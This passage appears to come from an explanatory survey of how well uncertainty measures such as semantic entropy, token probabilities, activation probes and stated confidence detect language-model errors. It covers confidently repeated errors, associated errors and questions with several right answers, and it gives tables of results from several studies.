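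If the activations for repeated errors differ from those for right answers, then hiding them harms users most where sampling fails. Tan and colleagues compared several methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used two versions of each test set with the same right answers, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only errors that varied. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

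| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on these errors, because the researchers selected only errors that did not vary across samples. It did worse than guessing because some correct answers did vary, so it rated them as more uncertain than the errors. The probe lost much less accuracy, which is good evidence that activations contain information about repeated errors that sampling misses. P(True), which does not need activations, recovered some of that information.

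For the test on self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues trained the probes with only self-consistent errors as the wrong examples. A user would not normally have this advantage. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might learn mainly to detect the ones that are easier to recognise.

The last row of the table also matters for users who can see only the text. It comes from a weighted average of two scores, one from the original probe and one from a probe on a second model that reads the question and the finished answer. Four such readers were tested on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions.

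| Second model | Qwen2.5-7B's own activations | Second model's activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

A model less than half the size of the one that wrote the answers did almost as well from the text. The writing model's activations added 0.02 to 0.03 to these small readers, 0.005 to Llama 3.1 70B and nothing to Qwen2.5-72B. These gains show roughly how much a user who has only the text loses by not having the activations. The first two rows are the better guide for users of the strongest commercial models, because the open models they could use as readers are weaker than the model that wrote the answers.

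*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes of a model's activations mostly detect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, and that it can recall a wrong association in the same way as a fact. Activations may therefore be less useful for catching these errors than expected. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which could lead a model to say correctly that he studied there and incorrectly that he was born there.

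Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the probabilities changed more than they did for the average right answer, the researchers classed the error as associated, meaning it depended on something the model had stored about the person. They classed the other errors as unassociated. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated. The researchers then tested how well different scores separated each type of error from right answers.

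| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The probe beat sampling by only 0.07 for Llama and 0.01 for Mistral on associated errors. Training Llama to refuse also failed to separate these errors from facts. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new unassociated errors, but it refused associated errors (28%) about as often as questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training it directly on associated errors raised the 28% only to 33%.

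Associated errors are more common in answers about well-known people. They made up 1% of Llama's answers about the least popular group and 14% of those about the most popular, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page visits. A user who trusts a model more on familiar topics would be more exposed to these errors, which both probes and sampling tend to miss.

Associated errors overlap with facts partly because the researchers selected errors that depended on the person's name as strongly as right answers do, which made some similarity in the activations inevitable. Associated errors also don't always repeat, as the sampling score of 0.62 shows. The probe read only the last layer, whereas Tan and colleagues chose the best layer for each model. These differences could explain why Tan and colleagues found a stronger signal. Both studies found that probes have more trouble with errors the model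 makes confidently.

Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The researchers restarted each failed attempt from several points and sorted the failures into three types by how often the new continuations reached the right answer. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the start. In a near miss, it could still succeed when restarted from late in the attempt. In the remaining failures, a single step turns a recoverable attempt into one that almost never succeeds.

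A probe was trained on right and wrong final answers, and a failure counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8B model, the probe missed 47% of near misses and 81% of failures caused by a single step. Its miss rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%. The probe therefore caught a larger share of the failures that a text-only user might find by asking again than of those where another attempt was least likely to help.

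The activations may contain more than this probe used. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, rated a single-step failure above a near miss in only 40% of pairs, compared with 76% for the first. The two probes differed in several ways besides their labels, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The first probe was also only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.81) than a classifier that used eleven features of the 8B model's written reasoning, such as how often it backtracked (0.77).

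This is only indirect evidence about repeated errors, because a model that cannot solve a problem might give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Sampling several answers would reveal the problem only if the answers differ.

### When right answers vary

Sampling can also overstate a model's uncertainty when the model gives different answers that are all correct. For questions such as "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", Tomov and colleagues estimated the ideal distribution of answers from how often each correct answer appears together with the subject in text. This gave Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that matched these shares would have an entropy of 0.63, even though it had nothing left to learn about the question.

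With p\* for the ideal distribution and p for the model's, they divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

CE is the cross-entropy, the average loss when answers follow p\* and the model predicts p. H(p\*) measures the variation among right answers, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the model's own error. If there is only one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and the error is −ln p(right answer). In that case, a model that spreads its probability widely must give the right answer a low probability, so high entropy indicates error.

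This connection no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model splits its answers 0.67 to 0.33. On the Frozen question, its error is zero. On a question where only the less likely answer is right, its error is −ln 0.33, or 1.11. The entropy is 0.63 in both cases. Tomov and colleagues proved that no function of p can distinguish such cases, however many samples a user takes, and that disagreement within an ensemble of models has the same weakness. They also found that existing methods performed close to chance on two sets of questions with several right answers.

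The proof about p does not cover probes, because activations may also indicate that a question has several right answers. It also does not cover everything a text-only user can do. For example, the user can see from the words "name one" that different answers may be acceptable, or ask the model whether the question has more than one right answer.

Ambiguous questions often have a different effect. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares three versions of each of 539 questions. The first has one right answer, the second has several, and the third omits a detail needed to identify what the question is about, so the right response is to ask for clarification. The study tests 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score is no better than random at choosing which answers to reject and 1 if it is perfect.

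| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Every method did worse when a question had several right answers or left out a detail. Several right answers raised the uncertainty scores, while a missing detail lowered them, because the models tended to choose one interpretation and answer it confidently. In the earlier example of the 2022 World Cup, the hypothetical model switched between football and cricket. A real model might answer "Argentina" every time, which would be a confident mistake if the user meant cricket. *MAQA* (2024) also found that ambiguous questions hurt detection less than questions with several right answers did.

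The study did not test probes. A text-only user can reduce the problem by asking about each possible reading separately, as described earlier.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed putting an earlier answer into the prompt to test whether a model's answers vary because several are right or because it lacks knowledge. Seeing one answer should have little effect on a model that knows several right ones, while a model that is guessing should be more likely to copy it. The method uses the dependence between successive answers to measure the lack of knowledge.

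Suppose a model's first answers are split evenly between two names. If its second answers are still evenly split after it is shown the first, the mutual information between the first and second answers is zero. If it repeats the name it has just been shown 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. A user can estimate both figures from text alone. But the method works only if the model's answers vary. A model that always wrongly answers that 3691 is not prime also has a mutual information of zero, so the method can't distinguish its error from knowledge.
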